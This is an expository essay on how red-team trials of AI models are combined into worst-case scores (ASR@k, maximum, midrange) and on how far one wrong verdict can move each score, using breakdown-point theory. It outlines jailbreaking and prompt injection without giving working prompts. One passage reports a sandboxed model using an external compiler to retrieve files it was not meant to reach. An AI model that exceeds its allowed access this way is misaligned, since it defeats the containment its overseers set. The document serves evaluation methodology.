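# Worst-case summaries of AI red-team results and the breakdown point of the midrange

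## How many red-team trials become one reported score

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out how it misbehaves and how often. The attackers may be people typing messages, or programs that write and send thousands of them. Some try to get a chatbot to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse (jailbreaking). Others plant instructions in a web page or document to see whether a model that reads it follows them (prompt injection).

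Red teams traditionally looked for examples of what could go wrong, but increasingly they also report numbers (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). This requires a rule for combining the results of many attacks into one figure. A common choice is to report the worst result, such as the highest severity score or whether any attack worked. These scores are worst-case summaries because the most harmful result determines their value.

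Statisticians distrust summaries that depend on extreme values, such as the midrange, which is the average of the smallest and largest values in a sample. A statistic's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of observations that, if replaced, can move the statistic arbitrarily far. The midrange has a breakdown point of zero because one bad observation can move it without limit. Whether a worst-case red-team score has the same defect depends on how the score is produced.

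### From a goal to a verdict

A test begins with a goal, the harmful outcome the attackers want. The goal might be to get instructions for building a phishing website or, if the model operates a web browser, to make it obey a command hidden in a page. A trial is one attempt at a goal, including the model's response and a verdict on it from a judge, either a person or a program.

Judges differ a good deal in what they examine. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied three of them to eight attack methods. The crudest was keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases, whatever else it contains. Another was a classifier that gives each response a risk score, with anything above 0.5 counting as a success. For the last, a language model followed the written scoring instructions of StrongREJECT,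 an existing benchmark. It decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The published formula combines the three:

$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625, which is above the study's threshold of 0.5. The yes-or-no verdict comes from comparing this severity score with the threshold, so moving the threshold can change the verdict on the same answer.

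The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published ASRs generally give the share of *goals* that the attackers achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. If each goal gets a single trial, the result is the one-shot ASR. If a goal gets several trials, somebody has to choose a rule for combining their results.

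### Why the same prompt gives different responses

Repeating a trial is useful because a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. The variation comes mainly from how the model generates text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every candidate, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

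Responses vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which it adds numbers. Users can't see or control how busy the server is. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied, and everything after that token may then differ. In one test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 distinct responses.

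Agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, vary more. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can become a different search query or tool call. The new query or call returns different material, which shapes the next step. Web pages also change and databases time out, and fixing the random seed doesn't prevent either.

This variation can change the result of a safety test. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model. In the baseline run, none of the requests succeeded under either keyword matching or the StrongREJECT-style judge. The researchers then collected 100 responses to each unchanged request, at the default temperature of the software they used. Every request had at least one success under keyword matching, and 25 of the 50 had one under the stricter judge.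 Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which is a reason to be wary of the keyword-matching figure.

### Combining the scores

Suppose a red team runs ten trials with the same goal, and a judge rates the severity of each response from 0 (harmless) to 10. The scores, in ascending order, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. Most of the responses are mildly harmful, and none are severely harmful.

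| Summary | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the scores and divide by ten | 1.5 |
| Median | Average the fifth and sixth scores | 1.5 |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | 3 |
| Range | Subtract the lowest score from the highest | 3 |
| Midrange | Average the lowest and highest scores | 1.5 |

The mean, median and midrange agree only because the scores are symmetrical. The range equals the maximum because the lowest score is 0. On a scale that starts at zero, this happens whenever a sample contains a complete refusal, and the midrange is then exactly half the maximum. Refusals are common in red teaming, so the midrange will often add no information beyond the maximum.

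With yes-or-no verdicts, the simplest rule is to average over trials. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends rating a single attack this way, by running it *m* times, each in a fresh conversation, and reporting the share of runs that succeed. If a severity of 3 counts as success, two of the ten trials above succeed and the average is 20%. The alternative is to report 1 if *any* of the *k* trials succeeds and 0 otherwise. This gives 1 here, and would also give 1 if all ten trials had succeeded. With the threshold at 4, both rules give zero.

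Reports seldom stop at one goal. ASR@k is the share of goals that the attackers achieved in at least one of *k* trials, and computing it takes two stages. For *n* goals, with J equal to 1 when the judge counts trial *t* at goal *i* as a success and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{1 \le t \le k} J_{it}$$

The formula takes the maximum over trials within each goal, then averages these maxima over goals. Averaging within each goal instead would give the trial-level success rate, which estimates the one-shot ASR if the trials at a goal are interchangeable.

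Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the document in which the company describes its tests of those models, has both figures for the same trials. The test used 110 browser scenarios containing hidden malicious instructions, with ten attempts at each, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Without the product's safeguards, Fable 5.1 fell for 29 of the attempts, a trial-level rate of 2.64%. Those 29 successes came from 10 scenarios, so the ASR@10 was 10 out of 110, or 9.1%. Both numbers are correct. A reader who wants to know how often one attack gets through needs the 2.64%, and a reader worried about an attacker with ten tries needs the 9.1%. (Most of the successes, 21 of the 29, came through older models that take over from Fable 5.1 on certain kinds of content, so even the word "model" needs some care here.)

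The outer average also limits how much one trial can change the score. In that test, a single extra success could have raised ASR@10 by at most 1/110. A campaign-wide maximum, such as the highest severity across all 1,100 attempts, is another "worst-case" result, but it has no outer average, so one trial can set the whole score.

The order of averaging and taking the maximum can change the score. Suppose there are two goals and two jailbreak templates, and each template achieves a different goal. Taking the maximum within each goal and then averaging gives 100%, because each goal was achieved by one of the templates. Averaging over goals for each template and then reporting the better template gives 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the label "Top-1" for each of these procedures, and no standard vocabulary for distinguishing them.

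They also re-examined a comparison in which one jailbreak method had an ASR of 89% and another 31%. The higher figure came from the most promising of 392 responses per goal, the lower from a single response per goal. In their terms, the two figures have different estimands, meaning they are meant to estimate different quantities in the world, so a larger sample of goals would not have made them comparable.

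### Lucky trials and anomalous trials

A trial can stand out from the rest for two reasons. It may be lucky for the attacker, meaning that the model did the harmful thing but would seldom do so again under the same conditions. Or it may be anomalous, meaning that the recorded score is wrong because of an error by the judge or in the test setup.

Anthropic describes a seemingly lucky trial from an outside partner's tests of Fable 5.1. The model was running in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files that should have been out of its reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test. The model did retrieve the files, so the record of the event was accurate even if the setup was at fault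 for leaving a hole in the sandbox. The partner and Anthropic both considered the incident minor, which is a judgement about how severe it was and doesn't affect whether it happened.

The translation attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested produced examples of the other kind. These attacks put a harmful request into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic and translate the response back into English. Keyword matching counted them as achieving all 50 goals against Vicuna, another older open-weight model. The researchers read one final response for each goal and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Those responses gave no help, but they counted as successes because they contained no refusal phrase. A harmless or useless response that the judge counts as a success is called a false positive. The test environment can also cause false positives. For example,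 a checking program might find a file left over from an earlier run and log a break-in that never happened.

Anomalous trials need not be rare, as the 31 translations show. A judge that misreads a certain kind of response will probably misread it every time, so rerunning the trial may reproduce the error, whereas an attack that succeeded by luck will usually fail when repeated. Rerunning is therefore a poor way to tell whether an extreme result is an error or a real success. Somebody has to read the response and, for an agent, check what happened in the environment.

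Readers cannot tell from the reported score whether an extreme trial was lucky or anomalous. Adding an eleventh trial with a severity of 10 to the example above raises the maximum to 10 whether the model wrote something dangerous or the judge misread a harmless reply. If the trial was lucky, a summary that smoothed away the jump would hide a failure that a patient attacker could find. Chouldechova and colleagues note that much red teaming serves as a kind of "existence proof", and one real success is enough for that purpose. If the trial was anomalous, the 10 reflects the judge's error rather than the model's behavior. To determine whether worst-case scores share the weakness of the midrange, we need to know how far one trial can move the score and how a reader could tell whether that trial was lucky or anomalous.

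## How far one trial can move the maximum, the range and the midrange

In 1967 the statistician J. L. Hodges studied what he called the "tolerance of extreme values" of different estimates. Frank Hampel drew on that work when he introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis, as he recalled in a comment on Davies and Gather's *Breakdown and Groups* (2005). *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971) brought his idea to a wider audience. Hampel's definition was asymptotic, describing how a statistic behaves as the sample becomes infinitely large. A red team runs a finite number of trials, so it needs a finite-sample version. Donoho and Huber published one in 1983, and Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, used it to study methods of fitting lines to data.

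The finite-sample version works by replacement. Take a sample *x* of *n* observations and a statistic *T*, such as the mean. Choose any *m* of the observations and change them to any values at all. The most that this can move the statistic is

$$b(m) = \sup_{x'} \left| T(x') - T(x) \right|$$

where *x′* stands for any sample that differs from *x* in at most *m* places. ("Sup" means the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest.) The breakdown point is the smallest *m* that makes this movement infinite, as a fraction of the sample:

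$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\{\,m : b(m) = \infty\,\}$$

The breakdown point is defined as if an opponent who can see the whole sample chose which observations to corrupt and what to replace them with. The definition doesn't depend on how likely those values are in practice. Loh (2023), in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data.

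Authors calculate the breakdown point in two slightly different ways. Donoho and Huber use the smallest number of replacements that breaks a statistic. Loh's slides and a set of MIT lecture notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), use the largest number it can withstand, which is one fewer. The mean and the midrange of ten scores therefore both have a breakdown point of 1/10 by the first count and 0 by the second. For *n* scores, the first count gives 1/*n*, which tends to zero as the sample grows, and the second gives exactly zero.

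### Why one observation is enough

Suppose that somebody replaces one observation in a sample with a number *t* that is larger than all the others. Call the smallest of the remaining observations *a* and their sum *S*. The new values are

$$\text{maximum} = t, \qquad \text{range} = t - a, \qquad \text{midrange} = \frac{a+t}{2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{S+t}{n}$$

All four grow without limit as *t* does. One replacement breaks each of them, so each has a breakdown point of 1/*n*.

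The median can withstand many more extreme scores. With ten scores, it is the average of the fifth and sixth in ascending order. If four of the scores become enormous, they fill the seventh to tenth places, and the fifth and sixth are still original scores. A fifth enormous score takes the sixth place and makes the median enormous too, so the breakdown point is 5/10. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the general formula as (*n* + 1)/2, rounded down and then divided by *n*. This is 6/11 for eleven scores and very close to one half for large samples.

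If adding the same amount to every observation adds that amount to a statistic, as it does for the mean, median, midrange and maximum, the statistic's breakdown point can't be much higher than one half. Hannu Oja, another of the statisticians who commented on *Breakdown and Groups*, showed why with a simple argument. Take ten scores and a large number *c*. Make sample A by adding *c* to the first five scores, and sample B by subtracting *c* from the last five. Every score in A is then exactly *c* higher than its counterpart in B, so the statistic is also *c* higher for A than for B. It can't be close to its original value in both samples. Each sample differs from the original in only five scores, and *c* can be as large as we like, so replacing five scores out of ten is enough to break any such statistic.

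### Equal breakdown points, unequal damage

A breakdown point of 1/*n* means that one observation, if extreme enough, can move a statistic arbitrarily far. It doesn't measure how far a particular bad value moves the statistic, and the four fragile statistics differ a lot in this respect. The example from the previous section had ten severity scores: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. Suppose one of the 3s becomes a 10.

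| Summary | Before | After | Change when the largest score rises by *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 10 | *x* |
| Range | 3 | 10 | *x* |
| Midrange | 1.5 | 5 | *x*/2 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.2 | *x*/*n* |
| Median | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Only the mean's entry depends on the number of trials. In a sample of 1,000 trials, the same change from 3 to 10 would move the mean by 0.007, but it could still move the maximum by 7 and the midrange by 3.5. Running more trials therefore dilutes one bad score in the mean and does nothing to dilute it in the maximum, the range or the midrange. (Adding the 10 as an eleventh score, instead of replacing a 3, gives much the same picture: the midrange is again 5, the mean is 2.27 and the median is 2.)

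The midrange inherits its fragility from worst-case scores, because it depends only on the maximum and the minimum. Averaging the two halves the effect of a bad value at either end. A bad value that raises the maximum changes both the maximum and the range by the full amount, since the minimum does not move to offset the change in the range.

The breakdown point is the same whether the extreme trial was lucky or anomalous, because the definition covers any replacement. David Tyler, also commenting on *Breakdown and Groups*, warned against reading the breakdown point as just the proportion of bad data that a method can tolerate. He pointed out that in computer vision, a small, tight cluster of points may be what the researcher is looking for. A rare jailbreak may likewise be what a red team is looking for.

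### The maximum breaks upwards, the midrange both ways

The usual definition of the breakdown point does not distinguish upward moves from downward ones. In a worst-case score, the two come from different mistakes, since a false positive can push the score up and a harmful response the judge misses can pull it down. Hampel remarked in his comment that an upper or a lower breakdown point alone is often sufficient. For the maximum, the two breakdown points are almost as far apart as possible.

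A theorem in the MIT notes gives the number of replacements needed to send an ordered value up or down without limit. When *n* observations are in ascending order, sending the value in place *j* down without limit takes *j* replacements, because the new low values have to fill every place up to and including *j*. Sending it up without limit takes *n* − *j* + 1. The maximum is in place *n*, so it takes one replacement to send up and *n* to send down, since it can't fall below any original score that remains in the sample. The minimum takes *n* replacements to send up and one to send down, and the second-largest score takes two to send up.

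Replacing one trial's value can break the midrange upward, with an enormous positive value, or downward, with an enormous negative one, because the midrange is the average of the maximum and minimum. Either replacement also makes the range larger, and the range can never be negative.

It takes *n* replacements to lower the maximum without limit, but changing one trial can still lower it as far as the second-highest score. The example has two 3s, so the maximum would stay at 3 if a judge wrongly scored one of them as 0, and would fall to 2 if the judge missed both. If the scores were nine 0s and a single 10, one such error would lower the maximum from 10 to 0. A success that happened only once is the result most exposed to this error, although it is also the sort of result that a worst-case score is supposed to preserve.

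For measures of spread, such as the range, statisticians usually count a fall to zero as breakdown too. Davies and Gather explain in *Breakdown and Groups* that people often divide by a measure of spread, which is impossible if it is zero. The range reaches zero only when all the scores are equal, which takes seven replacements in the example because the most common scores, 1 and 2, each occur three times.

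Ties can do more harm to statistics that are considered robust. The median absolute deviation measures spread as the median distance of the observations from their median. In a sample of eleven different values, five must be replaced to break it. Davies and Gather's 2007 paper has a sample of eleven in which the value 1.3 occurs five times. Changing a single observation from 1.0 to 1.3 gives 1.3 a majority, and the median absolute deviation falls to zero. So the breakdown point can depend on the sample as well as on the statistic. Red-team scores are full of ties, since judges often use whole numbers and every refusal gets a 0. If more than half of the trials at a goal are refusals, the median absolute deviation is zero however harmful the rest are.

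### Scores with a top and a bottom

The argument so far has used numbers that can grow without limit, but red-team scores are bounded. A severity score might run from 0 to 10, and an attack success rate runs from 0% to 100%. On such a scale *b*(*m*) is never infinite, so under the literal definition nothing ever breaks down. According to the MIT notes, a statistic confined to a bounded set (strictly, a compact one) "trivially" has a breakdown point of 1. The maximum would then count as perfectly robust, even though one trial can move it from 3 to 10.

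Xuming He's comment on *Breakdown and Groups* shows the same problem by cutting off any estimate at −*n* and *n*, so that values beyond a limit are replaced by that limit. The new estimate can't go to infinity and so never breaks down, but one bad observation can still move it all the way to a limit. He's advice was to "remember the spirit, not the letter" of the definition. A severity scale that stops at 10 has much the same effect as his cut-off.

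Tyler suggested a repair, which is to say that a statistic breaks down when it can reach the boundary of its possible values. "Arbitrarily far" then means "to the end of the scale". Davies and Gather showed in their reply that this fits the original definition if we measure distance differently. When reaching 10 counts as breakdown, the distance between two scores *u* and *v* below 10 can be

$$D(u,v) = \left|\frac{1}{10-u} - \frac{1}{10-v}\right|$$

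On this measure 9 is 0.86 away from 3, and 9.9 is 9.86 away. The distance grows without limit as the second score approaches 10, so the top of the scale takes the place of infinity. They added that one should decide case by case whether such a definition makes sense.

For severity scores, it makes sense for the maximum but gives odd results for the other summaries. The table shows how many of the ten example scores would have to change to break down each summary, first if scores had no limits and then on a scale from 0 to 10.

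| Summary | Up without limit | Down without limit | To 10 | To 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Range | 1 | impossible | 1 | 7 |
| Midrange | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

One replacement can still move the maximum to the top of the scale. Bringing it down to 0 takes eight replacements rather than ten, because two of the scores are already 0. The midrange, the standard example of a fragile statistic, now seems very hard to break. It reaches 10 only if the lowest score is also 10. One trial can raise it only to the average of 10 and the lowest score, which is 5 if the sample includes a complete refusal. On a bounded scale, then, the maximum is more vulnerable than the midrange to a single high score.

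I wouldn't read the last two columns as a ranking, and neither shows how bad a partial movement is. If one misread response moves the midrange from 1.5 to 5, the midrange is badly wrong, even though 5 is far from the end of the scale.

For statistics that can't go to infinity, Davies and Gather suggest comparing how far each one moves. On a scale from 0 to 10, replacing one trial can shift the maximum or the range by up to 10 points, the midrange by up to 5 and the mean by up to 10/*n*. By this measure, the maximum and the range are the most sensitive. It also distinguishes the midrange from the mean, which the counts of replacements did not.

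One trial can move the median further than its breakdown point suggests. Suppose eleven trials produced five scores of 0, five of 10 and one of 2. The median is 2, and changing that one score can move it anywhere from 0 to 10. The breakdown point of 6/11 guarantees only that, after up to five replacements, the median stays between the lowest and highest original scores. Here those are the ends of the scale, so the guarantee rules out no possible value. With yes-or-no verdicts and an odd number of trials, the median is a majority vote, and a single trial can decide a close vote.

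Oja proposed a different approach to breakdown, based on information. Suppose at most *s* observations are bad, and consider every value the statistic could take if those observations changed. In one of his definitions, the statistic has broken down when this set of values no longer depends on the good data. By that standard the maximum on a 0-to-10 scale breaks down only when all *n* trials are bad, because we can still learn about the good trials from a low score. If the reported maximum is 3 and at most one of ten verdicts is wrong, at least nine of the responses had a severity of 3 or less. A reported maximum of 10 supports no such conclusion, since one wrong verdict could have produced it whatever the other nine responses were like.

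Davies and Gather rejected this approach as "a complete break with the meaning of breakdown", because it leaves out how far the statistic moves. They have a point about the word, but the difference between a low maximum and a high one is useful to someone reading a safety report. The maximum would not be low if there were a few false positives, and a few overlooked harms can't explain a high one.

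### When the score averages over goals

ASR@k combines a maximum with an average, so its behavior lies between the two. With *G* goals and *k* trials at each, there are *Gk* verdicts. A false positive raises ASR@k by 1/*G*, the same limit as in Anthropic's browser test, unless its goal already has a success, in which case ASR@k doesn't change.

This is less reassuring when the errors are spread across goals. If no attack worked but the judge made one false positive at every goal, ASR@k would go from 0 to 100%. That takes *G* wrong verdicts out of *Gk*, or a fraction 1/*k*. With ten trials per goal the fraction is 10%, and with 100 trials it is 1%. One of the jailbreak methods that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined had 392 responses per goal, so one wrong verdict per goal would be about 0.26% of the total.

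Adding goals makes each wrong verdict count for less, but the fraction of wrong verdicts needed to reach 100% stays at 1/*k*. Adding trials per goal lowers that fraction without reducing the effect of a single wrong verdict.

Combining the same verdicts in other ways gives different results. A red team could average all the verdicts, report the highest success rate for any goal, or report whether any trial succeeded. The table compares these summaries with ASR@10 for 110 goals with ten trials each, starting from no successes.

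| Score | Most that one false positive can add | False positives needed to reach 100% | Share of the 1,100 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-level success rate | 0.09 points | 1,100 | 100% |
| ASR@10 | 0.91 points | 110 | 10% |
| Success rate at the worst goal | 10 points | 10 | 0.91% |
| Any success at any goal | 100 points | 1 | 0.09% |

The second and third columns express the same property in two ways, because if one error can add at most 1/110 of the scale, crossing the scale takes at least 110 errors. The worst-goal rate swaps the roles of *k* and *G* in ASR@k. One error can move it by 1/*k*, and a fraction 1/*G* of the verdicts can take it to 100% if they all fall on the same goal. Only the last score is as fragile as a maximum over the whole campaign.

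Actual results seldom start from zero. In Anthropic's test of Claude Fable 5.1, one false positive in each of the 100 scenarios without a success would have raised ASR@10 from 9.1% to 100%, but the trial-level rate from 2.64% to only 11.7%. A judge would have had to miss all 29 successful attacks to lower ASR@10 to zero. Missing one would have lowered it only if no other attack had succeeded in that scenario.

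The fraction 1/*k* assumes the worst arrangement of errors, which is one per goal. Randomly scattered errors would sometimes fall on the same goal, so it would take more of them to do the same damage. But a judge with a systematic flaw, such as the keyword matching that counted 31 translated requests as successes, can make the same mistake on one goal after another, and averaging over goals gives little protection against that.

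## What the midrange minimises, and whether that justifies reporting the maximum

The midrange is fragile because it uses only the lowest and highest scores. For the same reason, it is the single number that minimises the largest distance to any score in the sample.

The proof takes a few lines. Let *a* be the smallest observation, *b* the largest and *c* any candidate number. All the other observations lie between *a* and *b*, so the observation farthest from *c* is always one of those two. The distances from *c* to *a* and to *b* add up to at least *b* − *a*, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The largest distance *D*(*c*) therefore satisfies

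$$D(c) = \max\bigl(|c-a|,\ |b-c|\bigr) \;\ge\; \frac{b-a}{2}$$

The midrange minimises the largest distance to any value in the data. It is (*b* − *a*)/2, or half the range, from both the minimum *a* and the maximum *b*, and any other number is farther than that from one of them.

The mean and the median solve similar problems. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances from a point *c* to the observations *xᵢ*. The slope of that sum is −2 times the total of the differences *xᵢ* − *c*, which is zero only when *c* is the mean. The median minimises the sum of the plain distances. If more observations lie to the right of *c* than to the left, moving *c* a little to the right lowers the sum, which stops falling only when the two sides balance.

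Changing one of the 3s in the earlier example to a 10 gives the ten severity scores 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 10. The three criteria rank the same candidates differently on these scores.

| Candidate | Value | Largest distance | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midrange | 5 | **5** | 154 | 38 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 7.8 | **75.6** | 17.2 |
| Median | 1.5 | 8.5 | 80.5 | **16** |

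Each candidate is best by its own criterion, but the midrange is at least 2 points from every score in the sample.

*Instance-Optimal Adaptive Location Estimation via Multiscale Mid-Summaries* (Wang and Gao, 2026) describes an earlier method that covers all three. It raises each distance to a power γ and minimises the average. Setting γ to 1 gives the median, setting it to 2 gives the mean, and the answer approaches the midrange as γ grows without limit. At γ = 2, a distance of 8 counts four times as much as a distance of 4. At γ = 10, it counts 1,024 times as much, so the farthest observation almost entirely determines the answer.

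### When the extremes carry the information

The proof uses no probability. It concerns only the ten numbers in the sample, so it doesn't show whether their midrange is a good estimate of anything beyond the sample, though for some distributions the midrange is an excellent estimate.

The standard example is the uniform distribution on [0, 1], where every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Banhatti (2009), in *The luminosity-volume method*, gives the variances of the two estimates of its center from *n* observations:

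$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{midrange}) = \frac{1}{2(n+1)(n+2)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{12n}$$

With 10 observations, the variance is 1/264 for the midrange and 1/120 for the mean, a ratio of 2.2. With 100 observations, the variances are 1/20,604 and 1/1,200, and the ratio is 17. The midrange does so well because, once we know the smallest and largest values, the rest are scattered evenly between them and add no information about where the center is, so averaging them in only adds noise.

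The normal distribution has no edges for the extremes to mark. To find the variance of its midrange, start with the maximum. In a large sample, the maximum is roughly a fixed number that depends on *n*, plus a random part. For the standard normal distribution, the random part is a variable with a Gumbel distribution (a standard model for maxima, with variance π²/6) divided by √(2 ln *n*). The minimum is a mirror image of the maximum and almost independent of it, so the fixed numbers cancel in the midrange. This leaves half the difference between two such random parts. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the standard logistic distribution, as Nadarajah and Kotz (2005), in *A generalized logistic distribution*, note, and that distribution has variance π²/3. Halving a variable divides its variance by four, so

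$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{midrange, normal}) \approx \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2\ln n} = \frac{\pi^2}{24\ln n}$$

The Laplace distribution, two exponential curves placed back to back, produces extreme values more often. In its standard form, the random part of the maximum is the Gumbel variable itself, without the shrinking factor. The variance of the midrange therefore approaches π²/12, or about 0.82, as the sample grows, instead of falling to zero.

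| Distribution | Midrange, *n* = 10 | Mean, *n* = 10 | Midrange, *n* = 100 | Mean, *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.0038 | 0.0083 | 0.000049 | 0.00083 |
| Standard normal | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| Standard Laplace | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.020 |

The table gives variances, and the midrange figures for the normal and Laplace distributions come from the large-sample formulas. For normal data, halving the variance of the midrange requires squaring the number of observations, for example from 100 to 10,000. Wang and Gao call the midrange's accuracy for normal data "barely satisfactory", which seems too favourable.

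A severity scale has edges, as the uniform distribution does, but whether the midrange is more efficient than the mean also depends on how scarce values are near those edges. *The Midrange of a Sample as an Estimator of the Population Midrange*, a 1957 paper, compared the two for five symmetric populations of limited range, and the midrange was more efficient in all five. Qiu and Zhang (2026), in *On convergence of some normalized extreme order statistics*, studied symmetric bounded distributions whose density near each edge is proportional to the distance from the edge raised to the power *r* − 1. For the uniform distribution *r* is 1, and a larger *r* means that values near the edge are scarcer. They proved that the variance of the midrange shrinks in proportion to the sample size *n* raised to the power −2/*r*. The variance of the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so the midrange has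 the lower variance in large samples only if *r* is less than 2.

Their simulations were consistent with this, using 5,000 samples at each of seven sizes from 20 to 2,000. The midrange performed much better than the mean for the uniform distribution and still better for a semicircular one (*r* = 1.5). For a sharply peaked distribution with *r* = 2.5, it lost its advantage and was slightly worse than the mean in the larger samples.

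All these results assume a symmetric distribution, a more basic condition that red-team scores fail. In a symmetric distribution the mean, the median and the midpoint of the scale coincide, so the midrange estimates all three. In an asymmetric one they can differ, as they do in Banhatti's data. He suggested the midrange for testing whether quasars are spread evenly through space, using a ratio that would be uniform between 0 and 1 if they were. The ratios for his 76 quasars were concentrated towards 1, with a density close to 2*x*. That density has a mean of 2/3, but the midrange of a very large sample from it would approach 1/2.

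The midrange is an efficient estimator of the center of a uniform distribution, but severity scores are usually concentrated near the harmless end, so that efficiency is no reason to use it here. A model that refuses 99% of the time (severity 0) and gives a response of severity 10 in the other 1% will, after enough trials, have a midrange of 5, and so will a model with the proportions reversed. With yes-or-no verdicts coded as 0 and 1, the midrange is 0.5 whenever the sample contains at least one success and one failure.

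### The one-sided problem behind the maximum

Unlike the midrange, the maximum doesn't minimise the distance to the farthest score. In the example with a score of 10, the maximum is 10 points from the two refusals, twice the midrange's largest distance from any score. No number between the lowest and highest scores is farther than that from any score.

What the maximum does solve is a one-sided problem. It is the smallest number that no observed result exceeds:

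$$\max_i x_i = \min\{\,c : x_i \le c \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

The maximum satisfies the condition, and anything smaller fails it, because the highest observation is itself one of the results.

The two problems differ in how they treat mistakes in each direction. For the midrange, reporting a number 5 points below a trial's severity is exactly as bad as reporting one 5 points above it. Someone reading a safety report will often mind the first mistake more. Suppose that falling short of a score by one point costs *w* times as much as exceeding a score by one point, and choose *c* to make the largest cost as small as possible. The costs at the two ends, *w*(*b* − *c*) and *c* − *a*, are equal at the best choice, which gives

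$$c = \frac{a + wb}{1 + w}$$

With a lowest score of 0 and a highest of 10, the answer is 5 when *w* is 1, 8 when *w* is 4 and 9.9 when *w* is 99. It approaches the maximum as *w* grows without limit. The maximum is therefore the right summary for someone who will not accept any understatement of an observed harm and doesn't mind overstating all the other trials. That position is defensible for reporting how bad the worst recorded response was, but strange for judging which of two models usually behaves better.

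This kind of caution makes the chosen number more sensitive to errors in the highest score. If one error raises that score by a point, the chosen number rises by *w*/(1 + *w*) of a point, or four fifths of a point when *w* is 4.

Both guarantees cover only the trials that the red team ran. In the original example, before the score of 10 appeared, all ten scores were at most 3 and within 1.5 of the midrange. An eleventh trial with a severity of 10 would contradict neither statement, because both were about the first ten. Extending them to future trials requires an assumption about how those trials will resemble the past ones.

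### Worst observed and worst possible

Statisticians also use the word "minimax" for a way of making decisions, and there it means something more protective. Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, give the definition for estimating an unknown location μ from a sample **X**:

$$R^{\star} = \inf_{\tilde\mu}\ \sup_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde\mu(\mathbf{X}) - \mu)^2\right]$$

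The minimax criterion selects the estimation method whose highest average squared error, across all locations that could be the true one, is lowest ("inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for smallest values). The worst case here is a state of the world that need not resemble anything in the sample, whereas the midrange's property concerns the worst case among observations already recorded.

The estimator that minimises the largest distance to the data may not minimise the worst-case error. For normal data with a variance of 1, Eppert and colleagues show that the sample mean achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, 1/*n*. The midrange does not, even though it minimises the largest distance in every sample. For uniform data, the midrange does achieve the best possible rate, 1/*n*². The worst-case guarantee also depends on which distributions are considered possible. Here the location can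 be anything but the shape is fixed in advance, and neither estimator achieves the best rate for both shapes.

A hypothetical choice between two safety filters shows why this matters for red teaming. The figures measure the severity of the harm each filter lets through.

| Filter | Typed jailbreaks | Hidden instructions in web pages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 |

A developer who wants to guard against the worst kind of attack should choose filter B, whose worst figure is 5, compared with 9 for filter A. A red team that tries only typed jailbreaks will report maxima of 2 for A and 4 for B, and anyone comparing those maxima will choose A. Each maximum is correct for the attacks tried, but the developer needed a figure for attacks that nobody had tried.

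The worst observed result can also understate the true worst case even when the red team has tried the right kind of attack. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*, a 2024 paper, works through the simplest case, a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper end *A*. The maximum of *n* observations averages *nA*/(*n* + 1), which is *A*/(*n* + 1) below the true upper end. If *A* is 10, the expected maximum is 9.1 after 10 trials and 9.9 after 100. Multiplying the maximum by (*n* + 1)/*n* would remove the bias, but only because the distribution is known to be uniform.

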